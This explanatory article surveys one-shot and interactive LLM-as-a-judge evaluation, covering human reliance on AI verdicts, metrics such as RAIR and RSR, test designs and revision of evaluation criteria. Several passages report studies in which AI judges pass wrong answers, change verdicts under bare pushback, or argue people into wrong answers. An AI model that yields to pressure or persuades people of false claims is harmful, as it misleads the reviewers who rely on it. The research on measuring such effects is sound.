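# One-shot and interactive AI evaluation: when questioning an AI judge helps or harms human judgement

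## What one-shot and interactive AI evaluation are

An AI judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores, compares or labels a piece of work against stated criteria. Researchers use AI judges to rank chatbots and rate search results, tasks that human raters used to do. In one-shot evaluation, also called prompt-based evaluation, the AI judge receives a single prompt and returns a verdict, with no exchange afterwards. Interactive evaluation lets a person question the AI judge, dispute its verdict or change its criteria before the decision is final.

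*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains an example that can illustrate both kinds of evaluation. A user asked two chatbots what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds, and then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. The first chatbot gave a list that mostly repeated the phrase "increasing the money supply". The second gave a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The researchers showed both conversations to GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, which preferred the second chatbot and called its response "relevant and accurate". Although the conversations had two turns, this judgement was one-shot because GPT-4 read them in one prompt and nobody replied to its verdict.

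The preferred answer, from the second chatbot, contains a mistake. It states that rates on mortgages, car loans and credit cards may go up when the Fed buys bonds, but Bauer (2012), in *Fed Asset Buying and Private Borrowing Rates*, found that mortgage rates fell in response to the Fed's announcements of large bond purchases after 2008.

In an interactive evaluation of the same case, a reader who doubts the claim about mortgages could ask GPT-4 which way bond purchases move borrowing costs, tell it to grade accuracy separately from helpfulness, or object to the word "accurate". GPT-4 might then correct itself, or it might defend the claim so fluently that the reader gives up a justified doubt. The second chatbot would probably win either way because its rival gave no usable examples. The mistake may therefore be harmless in a ranking, but it matters much more if someone plans to publish the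 answer.

### The AI judge as a function

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define the one-shot case as a function:

y = J(x, C)

Here x is the work being evaluated, C is the context that comes with it (criteria, a model answer, sample judgements) and y is the verdict. The same work can get a different verdict when C changes. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, presenting the answers in both orders, and counted how often GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct. It did so 14 times out of 20 with the ordinary prompt, 6 times when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, and 3 times when the researchers had it solve the problem separately and pasted that solution into the prompt as a reference.

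The verdict y comes in several formats. In pairwise comparison, the AI judge reads two pieces of work and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten chatbots to 4,950 for a hundred. Direct scoring avoids this by giving each piece its own number, but Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the underlying model changes. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes rubrics as replacing one overall judgement with a yes or no on each criterion, and each task can have its own list of criteria. A rubric for the bond question might have one item for whether the answer gives three examples and another for whether each example gets cause and effect the right way round, which GPT-4's praise did not separate.

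A person who interacts with an AI judge adds to C and leaves x unchanged. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) bases its experiments on this idea. It holds two chatbot answers fixed, varies only the conversation that follows the verdict, and attributes any systematic change in the verdict to that conversation. The paper notes that many evaluation pipelines are one-shot, although the models inside them can readily justify or revise a decision if someone asks.

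Some newer AI judges gather evidence before deciding, for instance by running code or looking up a document, rather than relying only on what they are given. You et al. call this "Agent-as-a-Judge". It counts as interactive evaluation only if a person can also step in.

### What a person can do besides approve

"Interaction" covers quite different activities, one of which is setting and revising the criteria. In EvaluLLM, an IBM prototype described in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), the user writes criteria in ordinary language and runs an AI judge over pairs of outputs. The user then picks favourites from the same outputs without knowing which model wrote which, and the tool reports how often person and AI agree. Where they disagree, the user can read the AI's reasons, rewrite the criteria and run everything again. One of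 the eight practitioners who tried it struggled because he had to write criteria before seeing any outputs. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call the underlying problem criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria partly by grading.

A person can also ask for reasons or evidence without changing the criteria. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave people sample prompts for questioning ChatGPT, including requests for supporting sources and for how confident it was. Another sample prompt, "I think you are wrong. Try again", disputes the answer but adds no information about the question. If the model then changes its answer, it has responded to pressure, whereas a request for sources at least gives the person something to check.

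A person who edits an AI judge's verdict makes the final decision, whereas a person who disputes it has to get the judge to issue a different one. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) presents a document-review tool that supports editing. Reviewers first complete their own evaluation, then see it beside the AI's, with excerpts from the document as evidence for each criterion. They can annotate the AI's output and flag faulty reasoning, and the tool logs their corrections to improve later evaluations.

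None of this describes somebody who receives a finished verdict and clicks "accept", though such a person is often said to be "in the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that the phrase covers very different arrangements, including one where an annotator only labels training examples when the system requests them. UK data protection law is stricter. The regulator, the ICO, holds that human involvement in a decision must be active and not a token gesture or "rubber stamp", and under article 22A of the UK GDPR a decision without meaningful human involvement counts as solely automated.

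In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) use the same image for a risk in search evaluation, where tired assessors who verify AI labels may start agreeing passively. They suggest planting wrong labels among the real ones to see whether assessors object. The test would also suit interactive set-ups, because the option to question the AI has no effect if reviewers never use it.

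### Trust, reliance and the quality of the decision

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, stresses the difference because someone can distrust a system and still have to use it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

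*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students' opinions of an AI assistant did not match how they responded to its arguments. The experiment concerned AI advice in general, not AI judges. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Nobody told them which answers were correct. Afterwards, students whose assistant had been right in the first four discussions rated it as mistaken less often than students whose assistant had been wrong in all four. Yet when the assistant disagreed with them in the fifth discussion, it persuaded them 90% of the time in the first group and 89% in the second.

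Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer and an AI judge each decide whether 100 essays pass. The AI is right on 80. The reviewer alone would be right on 70, made up of 58 that the AI gets right and 12 that it gets wrong. Following the AI on those 12 is over-reliance, because the reviewer gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. Ignoring the AI on the 22 essays where it is right and the reviewer is wrong is under-reliance. A reviewer who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would get 92 essays right. Anything above 80 would be complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together decide more accurately than either does alone. Greater trust across the board can't produce this, because a reviewer who always follows the AI gets exactly 80 right.

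Many authors use "over-reliance" more loosely, for any acceptance of a wrong AI output. By that definition, the 8 essays that both get wrong would also count as over-reliance, even though the AI's advice did not make the reviewer less accurate on them.

To tell the 12 from the 22, a reviewer needs some sign of when the AI is likely to be wrong. The AI's stated confidence would do, if it had good calibration, meaning that verdicts it gives with 90% confidence turn out right about 90% of the time. The two AI judges that Dutta and Moharir tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, reported uniformly high confidence, even for verdicts that a few words of disagreement could overturn. (Psychologists also say that a person "calibrates" to an adviser, meaning that the person learns how far to rely on it.)

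Anchoring, the pull of a judgement towards a value or verdict seen beforehand, can distort the reviewer's side of the comparison. Dietz and colleagues cite several experiments in which assessors who saw an AI's answer first tended to conform to it even when it was demonstrably wrong. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form the 12 correct opinions that the AI lacks.

### Where the two arrangements came from

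AI judges began as a cheap substitute for human raters. Human rating is slow and expensive, and the older automatic measures, which mostly count how many words a text shares with a reference text, do badly on open-ended writing. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (May 2023), Chiang and Lee gave language models the same instructions, samples and questions that human raters had received. The models gave higher ratings to the texts that experts had also rated higher.

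A month later Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of chatbot comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Those figures leave out ties. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, agreement on the first turn of the conversations drops to 66% for GPT-4 and 63% among the experts. GPT-4 still agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other, but which chatbot did better seems much less clear than the higher figures suggest. Developers have since also used AI verdicts to train new models, both as reward signals and to filter training data.

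Research on how people use a machine's advice goes back decades. Ibrahim and colleagues trace it to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Psychologists have separately studied advice between people using the judge-advisor system, in which a person forms an opinion, hears an adviser and then decides. The "judge" in those studies is the person who decides, which can be confusing now that the adviser may be an AI judge.

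These older results may not apply to conversation, because the advice was usually a number or a choice between two options. In one study from 2000, people guessed the dates of historical events and learned which advisers were poor without being told the right dates. They could recognise a poor adviser by an absurd guess or a range of several centuries. Jones and colleagues suspect that an adviser who can argue in full sentences could persuade people despite such clues.

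### Two expectations about questioning an AI judge

In interactive evaluation, people question an AI in the hope of exposing its errors. In June 2024, Kim and colleagues studied 16 people who used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to answer factual and maths questions. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, kept asking, and reached the right answer. Another checked a source and found that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size for a Go board. But when participants went through the same questions again with follow-up prompts, they changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right, while their confidence rose in 19.

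The opposing fear is that conversation makes an AI more persuasive whether or not it is right. Zheng and colleagues found an early hint of this when they showed human raters GPT-4's judgement whenever it differed from their own. The raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. But the votes were preferences, with no correct answers to check them against, so the raters may equally have been deferring to GPT-4.

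Jones and colleagues had an answer key. In a later experiment with 420 students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to a question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence. It persuaded students in 42% of conversations, compared with 17% when they saw only a one-line hint naming the wrong answer. The hint gave no reasons, so the arguments may explain as much of the gap as the back-and-forth does.

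Persuasion is welcome when the AI is right and the person is wrong. The same research suggests that whether conversation moves people further towards true answers than false ones depends on what they already know. In the first discussion, which covered questions that students had answered confidently, the assistant persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the true answer and 57% when it argued for a false one. There was no such difference with bare hints, or in conversations about the questions students were least sure of. A reviewer who turns to an AI judge because the work is outside their field is in roughly the same position as students facing those questions.

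## How to test whether interaction improved a judgement

Suppose reviewers who can question an AI judge get 79% of their decisions right. How good that is depends on the alternatives. If the same reviewers get 60% right without help, the AI judge has helped them a lot. If the AI judge gets 80% right by itself, they would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict. If reviewers who only read the verdict also get 79% right, the conversation took time without improving accuracy.

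### Four arms

A test that can tell these possibilities apart has four arms: the person alone, the AI judge alone, the person shown a one-shot verdict, and the person interacting with the AI judge. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the conversation, because the person knows the verdict in both. The loan-approval experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) allowed this comparison, because one group saw only the AI's advice while others could explore the reasons for it through a dashboard or a chat.

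Reviewers who can question the AI and reviewers who can't should start from the same recorded verdict, because a language model may return different verdicts on the same work. That verdict also supplies the AI-alone arm without another run. Access to the chat should be assigned at random. If reviewers open it only when a case puzzles them, the cases with a conversation will be harder than the rest, and the conversation will look harmful even if it helps. People judging without the AI should have the help they would normally use. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), a trial of medical advice with 1,298 people, let the control group consult a source of their choice.

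Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use the better of the person alone and the AI alone as the baseline. Not every team needs to meet this strict standard. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list three increasingly demanding aims for human oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving complementary performance. A team that must keep a human decision-maker for legal reasons may be satisfied if the person does better with the AI than alone. But a team that could run the AI judge unsupervised needs to know whether its reviewers are making the decisions worse.

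### Answering twice

Someone who ends up agreeing with an AI judge may have changed their mind or may have held the same view from the start. To tell which, most researchers use a two-stage design in which the person records a judgement of the work, sees the AI's verdict, and then judges the work again. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

In an interactive arm, researchers can record a third answer after the person has read the verdict but before the conversation starts. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar multi-stage design, which separates the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation.

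Asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's output has drawbacks, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* as reasons for studying decisions without one. In many workplaces nobody records an independent opinion first, and people may anchor on their own first guess. People may also correct themselves just because they look at the work again. It therefore seems wise to have the person-alone group answer twice too, and to use separate groups for the one-shot and interactive arms even if the interactive group gives three answers.

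### Why agreement is not enough

How often people agree with the AI is the easiest thing to count, but it is a very poor measure of accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten two-option decisions, in which the AI is right on seven and the person follows it on seven, so the agreement rate is 70%. If the person follows the AI on the seven it got right and overrules its three mistakes, all ten decisions are right. If the person instead follows it on its three mistakes and four of its correct answers, only four decisions are right.

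If a test contains no AI errors, agreeing with the AI is always correct, so the most credulous reviewers score best. Even when the AI does make errors, people can agree with it more often without judging any better. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the recommendation of a risk formula (not a language model) in a randomly selected subset of cases. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with the formula by about 5.6 percentage points but did not change the rate of wrong decisions.

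More informative measures focus on cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. Suppose a reviewer and an AI judge each decide whether 100 essays pass or fail. They initially agree on 50 essays, and both are right on 45 of those. They disagree on the other 50, so exactly one of them is right on each.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Reviewer switched to the AI's answer | Reviewer kept own answer | Correct in the end |
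|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 35 | 28 | 7 | 28 |
| Reviewer | 15 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 37 | 13 | 34 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for four measures that fit this table:

- Agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. If the reviewer leaves the 50 shared answers alone, it is (50 + 37)/100, or 87%.
- Switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer, here 37/50, or 74%.
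- RAIR (relative AI reliance) is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI right. Here it is 28/35, or 0.8.
- RSR (relative self-reliance) is the share of cases in which the person held firm, out of those where the person was first right and the AI wrong. Here it is 6/15, or 0.4.

The last two measures, RAIR and RSR, come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). They should be used together because either is easy to maximise alone. For example, a reviewer who always adopts the AI's advice has a RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0.

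This invented reviewer started with 15 correct answers on the disagreements and finished with 34. Over all 100 cases, accuracy rose from 60% to 79%. But the AI judge alone would have answered 35 of the disagreements correctly and reached 80% accuracy overall.

### The break-even point

RAIR and RSR do not settle whether the reviewer should have been involved, because that also depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. Call this share p. In a two-option task, the person's final accuracy on the disagreements is:

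p × RAIR + (1 − p) × RSR

The AI alone gets a share p of them right. The person with the AI therefore does better than the AI alone when:

p × RAIR + (1 − p) × RSR > p

Subtracting p × RAIR from both sides gives:

(1 − p) × RSR > p × (1 − RAIR)

On the left are the correct answers that the person kept against a wrong AI, and on the right are the correct AI answers that the person refused. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

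p < RSR / (RSR + 1 − RAIR)

In the example, this threshold is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. The AI was right in 35 of 50 disagreements, so p was 0.7, slightly too high for the reviewer to improve on the AI's answers. The counts give the same result, since the reviewer kept 6 correct answers of their own but rejected 7 correct answers from the AI.

To beat the person alone, who gets a share 1 − p right, the condition is:

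p × RAIR > (1 − p) × (1 − RSR)

which becomes:

p > (1 − RSR) / (RAIR + 1 − RSR)

For the same reviewer, that is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. So this reviewer and AI judge achieve complementary performance only if p, the share of their disagreements in which the AI is right, is between 43% and 67%. As AI judges improve, p rises above that range unless reviewers also get better at telling when to overrule them.

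The range exists only if RAIR and RSR add up to more than 1, meaning the person switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Someone who switches equally often in both cases cannot tell good advice from bad, and the two limits meet at one half. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a similar result without using first answers. If a person cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones and the AI is better than chance, the person's expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's. For example, a person who follows a 70% accurate AI on a random 70% of cases has an expected accuracy of 58%.

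Some real reviewers seem to be in this position. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people predictions from simple decision-tree models that were right in 35 of 50 cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o. In one task, people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. With a single AI adviser, their average RAIR was 0.42 and their average RSR was 0.56. These sum to 0.98, so people were no more likely to switch when the AI was right than when it was wrong. The median person finished with 64% correct, below the AI's 70%. In another task, predicting people's incomes, RAIR was 0.59 and RSR was 0.49. At those rates, people would beat both their own first answers and the AI only if the AI was right in between 46% and 54% of disagreements. They finished with 71% correct, about level with the AI.

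### Choosing cases without distorting the result

The value of p in a test depends on which cases the researchers choose. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a text classifier, which is an older technology than a language model. The classifier was right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers selected test cases so that it was right on only half. People who saw its advice with the important words highlighted got 56% right, compared with the AI's 50%. Their RAIR was 0.39 and their RSR 0.69, which puts the break-even point at about 53%.

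On an ordinary mix of reviews, the AI would be right in about 84% of disagreements if its mistakes were unrelated to people's. At the same RAIR and RSR, people would get only 44% of those disagreements right, so they would do far better by always accepting the AI's answer. People might switch to the AI's answer more often if they noticed how good it was, but the participants got no feedback during the main task.

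Schemmer and colleagues had a good reason to add AI errors, because RSR depends on a kind of case that can be rare. In the invented test, RSR is calculated from only 15 cases, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.64, so the difference between 34 and 35 correct answers is far too small to support a conclusion. One solution is to oversample the AI's errors to measure RSR, then use the value of p from ordinary cases in the formula.

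The formula also assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out of RAIR and RSR because changing a shared answer doesn't show reliance on either the AI or oneself. In interactive evaluation, however, conversation may be most useful in these cases. A reader who had accepted the claim about mortgage rates, as GPT-4 did, might notice the mistake while asking about it. If questioning led the invented reviewer to correct 3 of the 5 shared errors and change 1 of the 45 shared correct answers to a wrong one, overall accuracy would be 81%, higher than the AI's alone. A test should therefore report accuracy on all cases as well as on the disagreements.

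When a task has more than two options, such as scores from 1 to 5, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, so the person's first answer is right in fewer than 1 − p of the disagreements. The comparison of counts still works if everyone's final answer is either their own first answer or the AI's. The person helps when the correct answers of their own that they keep outnumber the correct AI answers they refuse.

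### Finding out what went wrong

Guo and colleagues argue that when people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they may be following it too rarely or following it in the wrong cases, so the result alone doesn't show that they should follow it more. To separate the two problems, they compare the real person with a hypothetical one who follows the AI exactly as often but picks the best cases in which to do so.

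The invented reviewer switched 37 times. A perfect chooser who had to switch 37 times would accept all 35 correct AI answers and 2 wrong ones, and get 48 of 50 cases right. Of the reviewer's 16 final errors, 2 therefore come from how often they switched and 14 from switching on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues use a more realistic ideal, someone who makes the best use of the information shown, which may not always reveal the right answer. Telling this reviewer to trust the AI more or less would address little of the problem. Evidence that helps them tell the AI's good verdicts from its bad ones could help more.

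### Scoring confidence

Whether confidence can serve as such evidence depends on how well calibrated it is. One of two common measures is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a verdict is correct and the outcome, counted as 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A verdict given with 90% confidence scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Ten such verdicts with seven right average 0.25, the same score an AI judge would get by stating 50% every time.

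Expected calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The ten verdicts above have a gap of 0.2. If another ten have 60% confidence and six are right, their gap is zero, and the expected calibration error for all twenty is 0.1.

An AI judge can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help a reviewer decide which verdicts to question. For example, an AI judge that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong verdicts. Its Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0 for an AI judge that is always certain and always right.

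The same scores can be applied to people's confidence before and after they see the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* used a simpler check. After each batch of six questions, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly, and the study subtracted the true number from that estimate.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) says that some researchers take the shortcut of calling reliance appropriate when people follow the AI more often as its confidence rises. The paper instead judges reliance by outcomes, which seems safer for AI judges because GPT-4o's uniformly high confidence revealed little.

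### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires are easy to run and may help predict whether reviewers will keep using a tool, but they can miss changes in reliance. In the hotel-review experiment, participants rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Average trust was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them. But RAIR rose from 30% to 39% with explanations, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while RSR hardly changed.

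A higher trust score would have been just as hard to interpret, because people can rely more on an AI both when it is right and when it is wrong. Confidence ratings have the same problem. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people became more confident after seeing AI advice in most conditions, including the speed-dating task, where they could not tell when to follow it.

### When there is no answer key

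All these measures need correct answers, which many evaluations lack. Experts can label a sample in advance, with the labels hidden from the AI judge and the participants. The experts should not see the AI's verdicts, because anchoring would make the AI look more accurate than it is. Random mistakes by the experts are less serious, since they shrink the differences between arms but do not tend to reverse them. The criteria must also stay fixed, because the labels will no longer match them if reviewers revise them during the test.

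If experts disagree, several can judge each case independently. Researchers can then compare each arm with the majority judgement, or use only the cases on which the experts agree. This measures how closely each arm matches expert opinion, which may be the best standard available when the question is which of two chatbots wrote the better answer. The experts must work without the AI, since reviewers who have all talked to the same AI judge may agree more because it has led them to the same mistake.

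Later events sometimes show whether a judgement was right, as when a funded project succeeds or a published claim fails. But decision-makers usually learn the outcomes only of work they accepted. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomly assigning which cases get AI advice can partly overcome this problem. In an invented example, one panel works alone and another works with an AI judge. Each receives 100 randomly assigned proposals and funds 40. Of the funded projects, 30 succeed and 10 fail for the first panel, compared with 33 and 7 for the second.

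Nobody knows how many rejected proposals would have succeeded, but random assignment means that both sets should contain about the same number of good proposals, G. The first panel funded 10 failures and rejected G − 30 good proposals, a total of G − 20 errors. The second panel, which had the AI judge, funded 7 failures and rejected G − 33 good proposals, a total of G − 26. It therefore made 6 fewer errors whatever G is, although neither panel's error rate is known. This method works only if the advice affects the outcome solely through the decision, so applicants should not learn what the AI said. For the AI alone, the method gives only a range of possible values.

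### Time and cost

Even if the interactive arm is accurate, it may not be worth the extra time. In a study by He and colleagues, participants took an average of 22 minutes with the AI's advice alone and 62 minutes with a chat powered by GPT-4. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that its authors knew of no earlier work focused on the trade-off between accuracy and time in AI-assisted decisions.

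A useful measure is the extra time spent per additional correct decision. If questioning the AI judge adds 4 minutes per case and raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, then 100 cases take 400 more minutes and yield 4 more correct decisions, or 100 minutes for each. That may be reasonable for a medical guideline but excessive for ranking chatbot replies. Running the model also costs money, and a long conversation costs more than a single prompt.

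Accuracy may also improve just because reviewers spend extra time on the work. Giving some reviewers the one-shot verdict and the same extra time, but no chat, would show how much of the improvement comes from the conversation. The team could also use that time for a second human reviewer, and testing this option too would show which use of the time prevents more mistakes.

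## Letting people set and revise the evaluation criteria

A fair test of an AI judge needs fixed criteria, but people often can't write good ones until they have seen some of the work being judged. This may be the best argument for interactive evaluation. If someone writes the criteria in advance and never revises them, an AI judge can apply them exactly and still measure the wrong thing.

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to interpret remarks from interviews with maths teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored the interpretations using ready-made criteria from Amazon's cloud service. One criterion was "faithfulness", meaning that a response stays grounded in its context. When an interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was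 astonished. Human raters gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5, but Claude gave it the equivalent of 2 because the response added information "not explicitly stated".

The raters cared about what the speaker meant, whereas the ready-made criterion favoured closeness to the words. The raters were using a rubric that the researchers had written beforehand, so the example shows why criteria should suit the task but doesn't show whether anyone needs to revise them.

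Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira provide more direct evidence for revision. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes several possible checks for each one and keeps the check that best matches the user's own grades. The practitioners evaluated outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets without extracting hashtags.

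Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and had to decide whether that broke the rule about hashtags. Two others came to opposite answers on the same question.

Few people would think of the hashtag problem in advance, so the examples helped there. It is less clear that the change to the proper-noun rule was an improvement. The participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit what GPT-3.5 Turbo usually produced. If they had seen a better model's outputs first, they might have kept the stricter rule.

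### Making a vague criterion precise

People usually revise a criterion by drafting it, running the AI judge on some examples, inspecting the disagreements, rewording the criterion and running the judge again on new cases. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a trial in a large undergraduate course, gives an example of why this is useful. A rubric may require students to understand "substitutes in consumption", goods that a buyer can use in place of each other, such as tea and coffee. Substitutes in production are goods that a producer could make with the same resources, such as wheat and barley. If a student writes only "substitutes", an AI often marks the answer as correct, but instructors do not.

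Suppose an instructor starts with the criterion "The student understands substitutes in consumption". She grades 20 essays, runs the AI judge on the same 20 and finds five disagreements. In four, the AI judge passed a student who had used the word "substitutes" without explaining it. In the fifth, it failed a student who never used the term but explained that people buy more tea when coffee gets expensive.

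For each disagreement, the instructor has to decide whether the criterion was unclear, the AI judge misapplied a clear criterion, or she made a mistake herself. Here the criterion seems to be at fault, because it doesn't say what counts as understanding. She changes it to:

"Pass if the essay makes clear, in any words, that buyers would use one good in place of the other. Fail if it only calls the goods substitutes."

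The instructor then tests the new wording on the original 20 essays to see whether it fixed the problem, and on 20 more that she has graded but not used for the rewording. Only the new essays give a fair estimate of how well the criterion works, because she reworded it after seeing the disagreements on the old ones. If she rewords it again after seeing the new results, she needs another new batch of graded essays. Once the wording works well on new essays, the AI judge can mark the remaining essays in one pass each, so she spends most of her time on the criterion rather than on individual essays.

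She should also check whether the rewording had any effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the similarly titled paper by Zheng and colleagues) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the responses unchanged. The verdicts should have reversed too, but they did so in only 16.8% of the pairs involving Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA, two families of open-weight models. Stronger models may follow the wording more closely, and she can easily check this by rerunning the old cases.

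Some criteria don't need an AI judge. EvalGen's users preferred ordinary computer code for word counts and formatting, which people find hard to check by eye. Numerical scores need more examples than pass-or-fail judgements do. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) points out that the criteria must capture both what pieces with the same score have in common and what separates them from pieces with other scores.

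### What practitioners change

Pan and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners about EvaluLLM, giving them the task of finding the best model for writing news headlines. The practitioners expected to revise their criteria several times. One said it was hard to express criteria in a way the model would understand, and hard to know "what it means for a title to be good". The group tended to start with accuracy and think about style later. They wanted templates to edit instead of an empty text box, and a separate result for each criterion, since a single win rate hides trade-offs. They also wanted to refine the criteria on a small sample before paying to run the AI judge on everything.

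One participant asked, "Tell me when to quit", but EvaluLLM's agreement rate alone can't show when to stop. The interviews collected opinions and didn't test whether revising the criteria made the AI judge more accurate.

Much of the same team later built EvalAssist, which supports both direct scoring and pairwise comparison. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 15 practitioners use it to evaluate summaries of a news article, answers from a company's HR chatbot and invitations to an office party. Each participant did all three tasks once with each format. Together they ran 131 evaluations, using AI judges built on open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral.

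Many participants narrowed their criteria, for instance by requiring an inclusive invitation to say "holiday" or "festive" and avoid terms from one culture. Some changed the scale, from "Absolutely, Somewhat, No" to yes or no, or from yes or no to four grades. Others added exclusions, such as a rule that a summary must not contain invented data. Participants also switched to a different AI judge or changed their own expected answer. Changing the expected answer raises agreement without changing the AI judge, which is fine if the person had made a mistake but worrying if they just gave in.

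Participants ran about 0.7 more evaluations per task with direct scoring than with pairwise comparison, and rated the AI's explanations 0.73 points more helpful on a five-point scale. Their trust in the AI judge did not differ significantly between the formats. Seven participants preferred direct scoring, four preferred pairwise comparison and four said it depended on the task. Those who preferred direct scoring felt more in control, and one pointed out that a ranking puts outputs in order even when all of them are bad. Those who preferred pairwise comparison found it easier to write one sentence than a whole rubric, especially for something as broad as a good summary. A later paper on the tool, *EvalAssist* (2025), also reports that users preferred direct scoring for structured tasks and pairwise comparison for subjective ones.

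Ashktorab and colleagues also noticed that criteria became too specific as people adjusted them. One participant's criterion for a good summary was that it described a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with the price and date. That might work for summaries of one article about an auction, but it is useless for any other. The researchers recommend showing people varied examples while they write their criteria.

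### Whether revision makes the AI judge more accurate

The best evidence on this question is discouraging. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people, nearly all graduate students, to write instructions for GPT-4o to label tweets about COVID as they would themselves, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Participants revised their instructions at least four times after looking at the results, then labelled 50 other tweets by hand. The researchers tested the successive versions of the instructions on those 50 tweets.

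On average, GPT-4o matched 54.2% of a person's labels with the first version of the instructions and only 55.3% after four revisions. Accuracy rose for nine people, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. With 50 tweets, one label changes a person's accuracy by two percentage points, so some of these individual changes are probably noise.

Seeing more examples may have helped people improve their instructions. Six out of ten people who received 50 labelled tweets in each round finished with better instructions than they started with, compared with three out of ten of those who received 10.

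Reading GPT-4o's explanations seemed to do the opposite. Only 2 of the 8 people who read them finished with better instructions, compared with 7 of the 12 who did not. Readers also made smaller changes to their rules, and their own labels were more alike. The researchers think the explanations drew people towards the model's view when they were supposed to be teaching it theirs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the analysis counted two people who turned the explanations off as non-readers, and the readers started with more accurate instructions. Still, if people had drifted towards the model's view by the time they labelled the 50 tweets, their final instructions should have looked more accurate, and they did not.

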